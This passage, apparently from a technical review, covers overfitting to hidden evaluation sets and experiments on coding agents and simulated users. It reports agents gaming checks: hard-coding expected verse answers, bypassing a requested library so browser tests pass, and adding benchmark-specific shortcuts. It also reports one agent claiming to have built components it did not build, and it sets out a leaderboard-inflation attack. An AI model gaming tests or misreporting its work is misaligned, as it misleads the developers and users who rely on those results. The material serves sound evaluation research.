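The exponential part is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 can fall from its expected value. The factor k adds up the risk over all the candidates. Setting the whole expression to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n )

With 200 scenarios, the margin is 9.6 percentage points for a single candidate. For 1,000 candidates it is 16.3 points, so with 95% confidence all 1,000 scores are within that distance of their true values. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of candidates, k, only through log k. Reducing it to 5 points for 1,000 candidates would take about 2,100 scenarios.

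These margins assume that the scenarios are independent. Running each of 200 scenarios a hundred times does not produce 20,000 independent scenarios. If a model wrote the 200 by varying ten templates, the set may hold little more information than ten scenarios would, and with ten scenarios the margin for a single candidate is 43 points.

### When scores guide the next version

In a software factory, the builder submits a version, receives a score and uses it to decide what to write next, so the candidates are not fixed in advance. Scoring successive versions on the same hidden scenarios, when each version depends on earlier scores, is called adaptive reuse. The second version depends on the hidden scenarios through the first score, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

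Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how badly the bound can fail. Suppose the hidden set consists of 200 requests to open a file, and the program must allow or refuse each one. The builder submits 1,000 programs, each with a fixed answer to every possible request, chosen as if by tossing a coin. Their true success rate is 50%. The best scores about 61% by luck, which is well within the 16.3-point margin. The builder then discards every program that scored below 50% and writes one more, which answers each request by a majority vote of the remaining programs.

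The retained programs agree with the hidden answers about 53% of the time on average, and the vote adds up these small agreements. The new program therefore scores about 89% on the hidden set, even though the builder has never seen a hidden request. On fresh requests it is still right only half the time, because it has learned nothing about who may open which file. Blum and Hardt prove that the overstatement from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of programs submitted.

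A search that keeps high-scoring versions and combines parts of them does something similar, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Its candidates can contain accidental matches to the hidden set along with real improvements.

### How much a score, a message and a trace reveal

The damage depends on how much the builder learns about the hidden set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule for limiting it. If all the feedback so far would fit into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ different feedback histories, so the builder could have written at most 2ᵇ different versions in response. The probability of a misleading score is then at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for a version fixed in advance.

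Return to the tool that disables only one of Maria's accounts, and suppose now that her scenario is hidden. After a run, the developer could return any of these:

- the score, 199 out of 200;
- a failure message, such as "The employee's second account was still active after removal";
- the full trace, with Maria's name, both account names and every request and response.

The score shows the builder only that something is wrong. The message points to the fault, which the builder can then repair in either a general or a narrow way. With the trace, the builder can write Maria's account names into the code, so her scenario has become a visible test.

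The next table applies the rule to 200 scenarios, each run once and marked pass or fail. It gives the margin at 95% confidence for the single version the builder writes after receiving the feedback.

| Feedback before the final version | Bits | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.6 |
| "Better" or "not better", ten rounds | 10 | 16.3 |
| Exact score, ten rounds | 77 | 37.7 |
| List of which scenarios failed, one round | 200 | 59.6 |
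| Full traces, one round | Thousands | No guarantee |

The guarantee disappears at about 572 bits, or roughly 70 characters of ordinary text, which is about the length of the failure message about Maria. These figures are worst cases, because much of a message is predictable and a builder that responds with a general repair improves the program for everybody. But we can't tell from the statistics alone whether a builder made a general repair or patched each reported case, so finding out requires fresh scenarios.

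Recent designs for self-improving agents restrict feedback for this reason. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, a method that returns only the decision whether to promote a new version and spreads its allowance for error over all possible histories of such decisions. Sion and April would give the builder a minimal example of each failure (the inputs, the observed behaviour and the guarantee it violated) but not the test code. These examples are more useful for repairs than the promotion decision alone, but each one uses up a hidden case.

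*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an improvement loop in which the rewriting agents never see hidden cases and the coordinating program extracts only the overall pass rate. On the paper's largest suite, one round of improvement raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The paper presents this agreement as its one defensible sign of generalisation, but the evidence is weak because the hidden-set gain is a net gain of only two cases. If only those two results changed, and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, both would improve by chance a quarter of the time. The paper's other hidden sets had four to eight cases and, by its own account, could detect little beyond gross failure.

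### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult one hidden set many times. It needs a visible set and a hidden set drawn from the same source. In the terms used here, it handles each new version as follows:

1. Compute the version's score on the visible scenarios and on the hidden ones.
2. Compare the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
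3. If the difference is smaller, return the visible score. The builder learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If it is larger, return the hidden score with random noise added, deduct one from a fixed budget and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

If a version scores 93% on the visible set and 91% on the hidden set, the builder receives the answer 93%. If it scores 97% and 80%, the builder receives an answer near 80%, and the budget shrinks. The use of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. Here the members are scenarios, and a builder that cannot learn much about any single scenario cannot tailor a program to the set.

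One test of Thresholdout used pure noise. An analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%. She kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then built a rule that predicted the label by a vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlation. She used the hidden set only to check the attributes and to test the finished rule, yet with an ordinary hidden set the rule appeared to be over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second test, 20 of the attributes did carry information, and the analyst still found a good rule with Thresholdout.

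The algorithm has three limitations. Its answers can be wrong by about the size of the threshold, the developer must retire the hidden set when the budget runs out, and the formal guarantee requires a very large set. For 1,000 versions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 17 million hidden scenarios. A team with 200 scenarios can still use the procedure, but the guarantee won't apply. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and write that the values needed for the proof are not meant for direct application.

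### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted a reliable public ranking for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit entries again and again. Their algorithm gives up on scoring every entry and reports only the best result so far. It works as follows:

1. Choose a step size, such as 5 points.
2. Score each new version on the hidden set.
3. If it beats the published best by more than the step, publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
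4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose the published best is 80%. A version that scores 83% gets the answer "80%". The next scores 87%, more than 5 points above the published best, and gets the answer "85%". The published figure can rise only about 20 times however many versions the builder submits, and most answers repeat the previous one, so the whole history fits into few bits. With a suitable step, the error grows at most as the cube root of log(kn)/n. When the builder sees every score, the coin-tossing attack makes the error grow as the square root of k/n, which is much larger after thousands of submissions.

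However, the builder doesn't learn about small improvements, such as the 83% version over the 80% one, or how bad a poor version was. The guarantee is also weak when there are few hidden scenarios. The argument behind the theorem requires about 50,000 of them to keep the error within 10 points over 1,000 versions with a 5-point step. Blum and Hardt offer a practical variant that replaces the fixed step with the standard error of the scenario-by-scenario difference between the new version and the best one so far. They call this test heuristic because repeated adaptive use invalidates the usual significance level.

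They replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition through the variant, and the rankings hardly changed. Under the coin-tossing attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed small. The Ladder can still be attacked, however. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the release of the best score, and proposes publishing an estimate from a random resample of the hidden cases instead. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when a contestant has several accounts, the number of hidden cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. By that bound, a factory that ran 50 agents in parallel and gave each its own best score would need about 50 times as many scenarios.

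### Why competitions overfitted less than theory allows

The worst case turned out to be rare in older machine learning practice. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, where contestants try to make the best predictions. Kaggle scores each submission on a public part of the test set during the competition and reveals the scores on a private part only at the end. If contestants had fitted their models to the public part, public scores should have risen while private ones lagged. The researchers found little sign of this across the 120 competitions, one of which drew over 35,000 submissions. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the possible effect was typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy.

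The exceptions, which matter for simulated test worlds, usually had very small test sets, or public and private parts that came from different sources. One competition with an unusually large gap had 209 cases in each part, about the size of the hidden set in the examples above. Small sets also make scores noisier, so adaptive reuse may not have caused the gap, but the reassuring result comes mainly from much larger sets. The study suggests 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the platform's first 15 years, also identifies competitions with large gaps.

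Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested something closer to a change of world in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about ten years to compare image-recognition models. The team built new test sets by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same sources of photographs, the same instructions and the same kinds of people labelling them. The models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

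They divided the fall into the effect of adaptive reuse, the effect of a changed source of images, and chance. Chance was too small to explain the fall, since the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images. Recent models gained more on the new images than on the old, whereas adaptive reuse should have made them gain less, because researchers had tuned them against the old set for longer. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new set was about 1.69 times accuracy on the old set minus 72.7 points, so a rise from 90% to 95% on the old set went with a rise from about 79% to 88% on the new one. The ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and found that they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

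This result is partly reassuring for simulation, because reusing the hidden set did little damage and the rankings carried over. But a change of conditions that the team had worked hard to avoid still lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 11 points, and a service twin usually differs from the live service much more than one set of photographs differs from another.

### Agents that search for thousands of rounds

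Blum and Hardt suggest that human researchers may overfit so little because they check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, which is in effect running the Ladder by hand. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tests a related idea on AI research agents. One agent, the explorer, uses a hidden validation set to guide its search for a better model. It then writes a short prompt for a second agent, which must reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data alone. A short prompt has no room for hundreds of accidental details about the validation set, so an improvement that the second agent can reproduce probably does not depend on them. Giving the same agents access to the validation data could steer them into overfitting.

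That exception applies to many software factories. A Kaggle contestant received a number, whereas a coding agent may receive a failure message or a trace and turn it into a special case in the code. The agent can also complete more rounds in a night than a contestant did in months. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that when language models wrote and selected programs in a search, the programs became fitted to the benchmark's particular settings, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

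*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It repeatedly revised agents and scored the successive versions on held-out problems, 900 in one case. Overfitting would have made these scores rise to a peak and then decline, and the study reports no such pattern. Each revision addressed the most common remaining type of failure with a remedy that applied to the whole type. The result is encouraging, but held-out scores can keep rising while training scores rise faster, and a developer relying on the training scores would then still expect too much.

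So the Kaggle and ImageNet results apply most safely to an agent that sees only coarse scores from a large hidden set. They are weak evidence that reuse is safe for an agent that reads traces from 200 scenarios over thousands of rounds. A developer can check for overfitting by setting aside another batch of scenarios, using it once at the end, and comparing the agent's score on it with the score on the reused scenarios.

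### A readiness score tested inside its own harness

A study from a company that sells no such caution short shows how far hidden cases can take a developer who stays in simulation.

In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) tests a readiness index for AI agents in healthcare and finance. He works at ProofAgent.ai, whose test harness (the software that runs and scores the trials) produces the index. The index combines four scores from 0 to 100: the agent's behaviour under test, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with regulations, and the organisation's control over it.

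He compared twelve configurations, covering every combination of the two fields, three language models, and either sparse or thorough instructions and safeguards. For each configuration, the harness computed the index from 25 turns of conversation containing traps, then used 10 turns with different traps to decide whether the configuration passed or failed. Eight failed and four passed, giving 32 possible pairs of a failure and a pass. The failing configuration had the lower index in 31 pairs and tied in the other. Counting the tie as half gives an AUC of 31.5/32, or 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

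Results on one batch of this harness's traps predicted results on a hidden batch, so the index doesn't reflect only the particular traps used to compute it. Prediction was easy, though, because the twelve configurations differed so greatly. Every configuration with sparse instructions failed, and among those with thorough instructions, only the two that used the weakest model failed.

The published figures also weaken the claim that the combined index is better than a plain behavioural score. Bousetouane reports an AUC of 0.80 for the behavioural score alone. But in his table of configurations, every failure has a behavioural score of about 52 or less and every pass has 96 or more, so the AUC should be 1. He also says that capping the index after a serious violation raises the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, but the capped and uncapped values in the table are identical.

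The same harness, with the same scoring models, produced both the index and the verdicts. If those models fail to detect a kind of harm to patients, it goes uncounted in both batches, and the AUC stays high. Bousetouane warns that the defect rates, including the 41.79% found over a further 10,000 turns, are not estimates of failure in production, because the traps are deliberately adversarial. The study contains no results from real patients or customers. Testing whether the index predicts such results would require running some of the configurations, including a few with middling scores, under supervision in a clinic or a bank, and having people who do not know the scores judge the outcomes.

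## Experiments on coding agents with visible and hidden checks

When a program does worse on hidden checks than on visible ones, the developer needs to know why, because different causes need different repairs. This shortfall, called the evaluation gap, is meaningful only if both sets of tests follow from the same specification. Otherwise a program can fail a hidden test because of a requirement missing from its specification, as happened in the pilot study by Sion and April. An agent wrote 20 short functions and passed the hidden tests for 19. The hidden tests for the other function included a negative number, but its specification gave no rule for negative numbers. In the main experiment, the agent built three small services five times each, and all 15 programs passed every visible and hidden test. So a capable agent with a precise specification and a small job may produce no gap.

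Larger jobs do produce gaps, and there are at least four possible explanations. In terms of the access-removal tool, they are:

- **Special-casing the checks.** The tool looks for the account names in the visible scenarios. A function that always returns "true" is the crudest version.
- **Leaving unchecked work undone.** No visible scenario mentions shared links, so the tool leaves them open.
- **Harder hidden cases.** The visible employees have two accounts each and the hidden ones have twenty, so even a careful engineer's tool would fail more often.
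- **Faulty checks.** The hidden check expects the exact message "Access removed" and rejects a tool that correctly reports "Access has been removed".

Special-casing and undone work are faults in the program. Harder cases may also reveal real weaknesses, but the raw gap between visible and hidden check results exaggerates how badly the agent did. Failing a faulty check is not evidence against the program.

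### Memorised answers in a recitation checker

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found special-casing by examining the finished code. Their company's software helps people memorise the Quran. It takes a speech recogniser's transcript and must identify which verses the person recited and divide the words among them, or detect that the recording is not a recitation. The researchers gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 258 transcripts from real users and an error score to reduce. An empty program scores 2.0. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 attempts or one hour.

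The first study had no hidden set, and its failure report printed the correct verse numbers. Claude's runs ended with errors of 0.062 to 0.088 and Codex's with errors of 0.005 to 0.010. But Codex's three programs had 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's had none. Some of these numbers may be legitimate constants, so the counts are upper limits on the memorised answers. One Codex program recognised a particular garbled transcript and returned its verse. All six programs used a similar general method, and Codex had only a modest lead after 13 attempts.

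In the second study, the researchers showed the agents 151 transcripts and hid the other 107. Codex's code no longer contained the verse numbers. The table gives the error for each run, and its last column leaves out the penalty for mistaking other speech for a recitation.

| Run | Visible error | Hidden error | Hidden error without that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
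| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex's average gap was 0.231, about 4.5 times Claude's 0.052. Most of the difference came from one recording. The hidden set held only two recordings that were not recitations, and Codex's second program got one of them wrong, which incurred a penalty of 0.5. Without that penalty, Codex's average gap falls to about 0.065, and its hidden error is 0.085, lower than Claude's 0.121. Codex's extra work on the visible score was mostly wasted, but it did not harm the general method.

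The study doesn't show which change stopped the memorising, because the researchers made several together. They added the hidden set, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Removing the answers might have been enough on its own, since Codex had been copying them.

The best program has since replaced the company's hand-built one. On the hidden recordings, the new program had an error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old one. Here too, a single misjudged recording accounts for 0.5 of the difference. The researchers also chose the best program by its score on the hidden recordings, so 0.079 probably slightly understates its error on new ones. Still, the hidden recordings came from real users, so they are better evidence about deployment than invented scenarios would be.

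### A perfect score from a library that does nothing

Special-casing leaves traces in the code, and new test cases usually expose it. Work the agent left undone can be harder to notice, because hidden tests may miss it for the same reason visible tests do.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive web table that lets users select rows, sort and resize columns, and move around with the keyboard. The agents had a working version in React, a web framework, and had to reproduce its behaviour in another framework, Angular. The researchers told them to write a reusable library, meaning code that other programmers could put into their own products.

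The checker ran 222 tests in a browser. A browser can't display a library on its own, so the tests operated a small demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. The checker reported only the name of each test and whether it passed, and the agents could not read the tests' code. The original React table passed all 222, so the tests required nothing beyond the requested behaviour.

Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, each worked three times under three conditions. In the first, they had no access to the checker. In the second, they could run it, but the instructions described it as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, they could run it, and the instructions left out that warning and gave less guidance on how to work.

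Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demonstration page called the library for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, or contained its own copy of each behaviour. They confirmed the result by replacing a library function with one that does nothing and running the tests again.

| Agent and condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Functions that bypassed the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
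| Claude, no access | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, access with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, access without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT, no access | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT, access with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT, access without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Agents without the checker delivered real libraries, but with many behaviours missing. They tested their work with small code tests that never operated the table as a user would. One agent considered trying the table in a browser but decided against it. Agents that used the checker got nearly everything to work on the page, but in 7 of these 11 runs at least one function did not come from the library. The GPT run that scored 161 had access to the checker but never ran the tests.

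One GPT run and one Claude run both passed all 29 resizing tests. Replacing the library's resizing code with code that does nothing had no effect in the GPT run but broke 12 tests in the Claude run. Another GPT run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, although the agent reported that it had built the requested components.

Comparing visible and hidden scores would not have revealed any of this if both sets of tests used the demonstration page. The evaluation gap could be zero even though the library didn't work for a customer who installed it. The simplest useful hidden check would put the library into a new page.

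Ma and colleagues conclude that using the checker led the agents to neglect the library. The experiment supports this, but none of the agents without access to the checker built a demonstration page, so the library was the only place they could put the behaviour. Adding a condition in which agents had to build a page but could not run the checker would separate the effect of the score from the effect of having a page. The difference between the two agents is also uncertain, because there were only three runs per cell.

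### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Code that passes its tests can still be badly organised, break something elsewhere or ignore a project's conventions. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems from open-source projects, scores an agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) by running the project's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined what these tests miss. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and decided whether they would accept each one.

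The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect changing standards or inconsistent reviewing rather than faults in the agents' work. To account for this, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the test scores.

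This is closer to the gap that matters in deployment, because the people who made the decisions would have to maintain the code. It isn't strictly an evaluation gap, since maintainers care about things that neither the problem description nor the tests mention. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they could not revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. Newer agents, or the same agents with feedback, might do considerably better.

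### When the hidden cases differ

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between results on provided and hidden cases for much larger jobs. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and allows 4 to 18 hours for each. Fourteen models made eight attempts at every task. A score of 0 corresponds to the starting solution and 100 to an estimate of what is attainable.

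On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could score both sets of cases in the same way, the finished work averaged about 18 points more on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. When they asked the models to forecast their hidden scores from the record of each run, the forecasts were too high by 21 points on average. Deliberate cheating explains almost none of the gap. Reviewers found attempts to gain points without doing the work in 1.3% of runs, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score.

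The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task | Source of the hidden cases | Provided minus hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on chess puzzles | Same as provided | 0.1 |
| Sizing concrete buildings | Same as provided | 3.1 |
| Speeding up the MicroPython interpreter | Same as provided | 25.1 |
| Shortening a database's record of changes | Same as provided | 54.3 |
| Designing an aircraft | Deliberately different | 13.2 |
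| Detecting bearing faults | Deliberately different | 66.9 |

Chess puzzles leave little room for special-casing because there are many of them and a model has to learn tactics, but the MicroPython task left more. In the runs that Cole and colleagues analysed in detail, GPT-6.1 Sol added shortcuts that made individual practice programs faster instead of improving the interpreter. On the database task, Claude Opus 5.5 tested only patterns that its rules already handled.

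The bearing task closely resembles surrogate world optimisation on a small scale. Bearings are the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly, and a damaged one changes how a machine vibrates. The agent had to process vibration recordings so that faults would show up on machines it had never seen. GPT-6.1 Sol built its own simulator and tuned its detector on the simulated faults, but these were far easier to detect than the faults on the new machines. It also assumed that some fault patterns would stay the same from one machine to another. Every submission by every model scored perfectly on the provided data, so an agent could not use that score to choose between its own versions. The average hidden score was 33.

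That 67-point gap can't be attributed to Sol's simulator alone. The benchmark's designers expected a gap because they chose hidden machines that differed from the provided ones. The hidden machines are also hard for everybody. The best known method, on which the task's target is based, has a balanced accuracy of only 36%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Measuring the simulator's effect would require runs in which the same agent worked without it.

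For the concrete buildings, Cole and colleagues scored the best-known designs and the work of six models on the same provided and hidden buildings. If the hidden buildings had simply been harder, both kinds of design should have scored lower on them. The gap between provided and hidden scores was 0.107 larger for the models than for the best-known designs, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

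The raw gap on this task, averaged over all fourteen models, was only 3.1 points. If the six models were typical, the hidden buildings must have been slightly easier for a good design, and the raw gap left out most of the agents' shortfall. Comparison with a reference design can therefore raise the estimated shortfall as well as lower it. Cole and colleagues report this comparison for only one task, so we don't know how much of the 18-point average would remain if the same comparison were made for every task.

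Provided cases were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest provided score gained 6.4 points on the hidden cases over a random pick, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. The models also ranked in much the same order on provided and hidden cases, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But picking by provided score worked worst on the tasks with the largest gaps between provided and hidden scores. Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points and ranked fifth on provided cases but eighth on hidden ones. In a task to rebuild machine parts from drawings, its best attempt reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 on similar hidden parts.

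More checking against the provided cases did not help. Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour to work on finished solutions to two tasks. In half of the runs, they told the agents to compare each change with the existing version and keep the original unless the change proved better. Those agents kept the original more often, but their hidden scores were no higher than those of the other agents. In 80 of the 92 continuations that made the work worse, the score on the provided cases stayed the same or rose.

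These figures come from unusually difficult tasks, because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent already did well. The average gap on ordinary engineering work could be quite different.

### Checks that reject correct work

So far we have mostly assumed that the hidden checks are right. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can write good checks themselves, as they may be asked to do in a software factory. Each of its 291 tasks contains one requirement in plain English, the code of a real Python project and a reference program that meets the requirement. The agent writes scenarios and checks, and is told to follow the requirement wherever the reference program differs from it.

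Zhong and colleagues ran the checks on the reference, on a faulty program that breaks the requirement, and on at least one other valid program that differs from the reference in ways the requirement allows. They counted the checks as faithful if they rejected the faulty program and accepted all the others. The faulty programs were hard to catch by design because each had already passed the project's own tests.

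They then repeated the experiment on 100 of the tasks but showed the agent the faulty program as its reference. The last column of the table compares faithfulness on those tasks when the agent saw the correct reference and when it saw the faulty one.

| Agent | Caught the fault | Rejected a valid program | Faithful | Correct → faulty reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 23% | 62% | 65% → 46% |
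| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 65% | 21% | 50% | 52% → 21% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 27% | 45% | 52% → 28% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74% | 15% | 63% | 68% → 39% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. An evaluation that counted only the faults caught would have put GPT-5.6 Sol well ahead of GLM-5.3, although the two were about equally faithful. Many errors came from agents treating accidental features of the reference as requirements. In the access-removal example, an agent might see a program that posts "Access removed" and write a check for those exact words.

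Claude Opus 5 caught 66% of the faults when it saw a correct program. It caught 33% when it saw the faulty one, and often ended up with checks that accepted the fault and rejected the correct program. This is direct evidence that a builder and its judge can share a mistake, which in this case passes from the code to the check. The drop is worrying for a factory that has a model write scenarios with the existing program in view.

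More scenarios would have caught only some of the missed faults. Where possible, Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' scenarios with ones known to expose the fault. The checks then caught about two thirds of the faults GPT-5.6 Sol had missed and half of those GLM-5.3 had missed, but only about a quarter for each of the other two agents. In the remaining cases, the check still approved the result even though the scenario exposed the fault.

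One weakness of the study is that two of the models it tested also helped make its materials. Claude Opus 5 wrote the faulty programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped vet them. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the tasks by hand and agreed with the models' judgments on 98% of them, which makes a large error in the materials unlikely.

Human experts also write faulty checks. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 23 tasks in which agents revive old software or write engineering programs from public specifications. While building and auditing the hidden checkers, they found 28 defects. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case the researchers had first blamed the model. Scores based on the original verdicts would have understated the agents' performance.

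The software that ran Sion and April's tests had a similar problem. It called every test without supplying inputs, so tests that needed inputs failed on every program, including the correct reference. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. With their most thorough verifier, a rule that blocked release after any failed test would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 builds. After they ran the affected tests properly, the number fell to 8.

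Such errors lower an agent's score. If developers use the faulty check to improve the agent, the agent may also learn to meet the false requirement, even when users would have preferred its earlier behaviour.

### Telling the explanations apart

A hidden set on its own gives only the total shortfall. Each explanation needs a comparison that changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that supports it |
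|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | Change names and values in the visible cases that should not matter | The program starts to fail |
| Undone work | Disable the requested part, or use it in a new program | The score stays the same with the part disabled, or the new program fails |
| Harder hidden cases | Score a fixed reference design on both sets | The reference loses about as much as the agent's work |
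| Faulty checks | Run the checks on several different programs known to be correct | The checks reject one of them |

Reading the code also helps detect special-casing, as the verse numbers show, but it is less reliable when the agent hides a shortcut inside general-looking code. Liu and colleagues suggest two easier ways to spot faulty checks. A developer can test whether the method the specification prescribes can reach the pass mark. And if several agents working separately give the same "wrong" answer, the developer should examine the checker before blaming the agents.

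In an invented example, a coding agent writes an access-removal tool that passes 95% of the visible scenarios and 75% of the hidden ones, a gap of 20 points. A careful engineer who has seen neither set writes a tool that passes 98% and 90%. The engineer's gap is 8 points, so perhaps 8 of the agent's 20 come from the hidden set being harder or its checks being wrong. The developer could find out which by reading the engineer's failures. The developer then changes the employees' names in the visible scenarios, and the agent's tool drops from 95% to 88%. This suggests that special-casing accounts for about 7 points of the gap, which leaves 5 for requirements that the visible scenarios never covered.

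The subtraction is only a rough guide, because harder cases don't necessarily lower both tools' scores by the same number of points. An agent's tool might work with two accounts but fail with twenty, while the engineer's works with both. The extra loss would then be a real weakness in the agent's tool that appears only in harder cases. Similarly, building size accounted for about half of the models' excess loss on the concrete task.

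## Experiments comparing simulated users with people

Hidden checks can show whether a program meets its specification, but they reveal little about how an agent will handle real users if a language model plays every user in the test. Some researchers have tested how well simulated users stand in for people by running the same agent with real participants instead. Others have trained copies of one assistant against different simulators and asked people which copy they prefer.

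### How tau-bench works

The two main studies with a fixed agent both use tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Yao and colleagues released in 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer and receives a short instruction that the agent can't see. For example, one customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer will exchange only the thermostat. The agent has the shop's rules, as well as tools for reading and changing a database, and must learn what the customer wants by talking to them.

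At the end, a program compares the database with the one final state that counts as correct. It also checks that the agent's messages included all the information the customer was supposed to receive. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the customer thinks of the service.

This design makes it easy to replace the simulated user with a person who gets the same instruction, while the agent, the database and the reward stay unchanged. Any change in the success rate must then come from the change of user or from chance.

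### The same agent with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people on all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations with an agent built on GPT-5.2. They then ran the same agent with 31 language models in the customer's role.

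The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. A developer who relied on that model would have overestimated the agent's success rate with people by 14 percentage points.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and a postcode, and then had to try again with a user ID. When the agent later asked which order it was, the person replied, "I am not sure." The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns.

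Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49% of its messages, and people in 15% of theirs. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, and GPT-4o was more likely to propose another approach. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers give agents an "easy mode". That is plausible, but the experiment changed all these habits at once, so it can't show which of them raised the success rate.

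To compare the simulators, the researchers built the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe the customer's behaviour: writing style, how much information the customer gives and how early, how the customer handles uncertainty and questions, and signs of frustration or changes of approach. For each measured habit, with a rate of M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

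100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o would score 100 on a behaviour if its rate matched people's. Its politeness rate is 49.0% and people's is 15.3%. Dividing twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two gives a score of 100 × 30.6 ÷ 64.3, or about 48. GPT-4o scores only about 7 on short messages.

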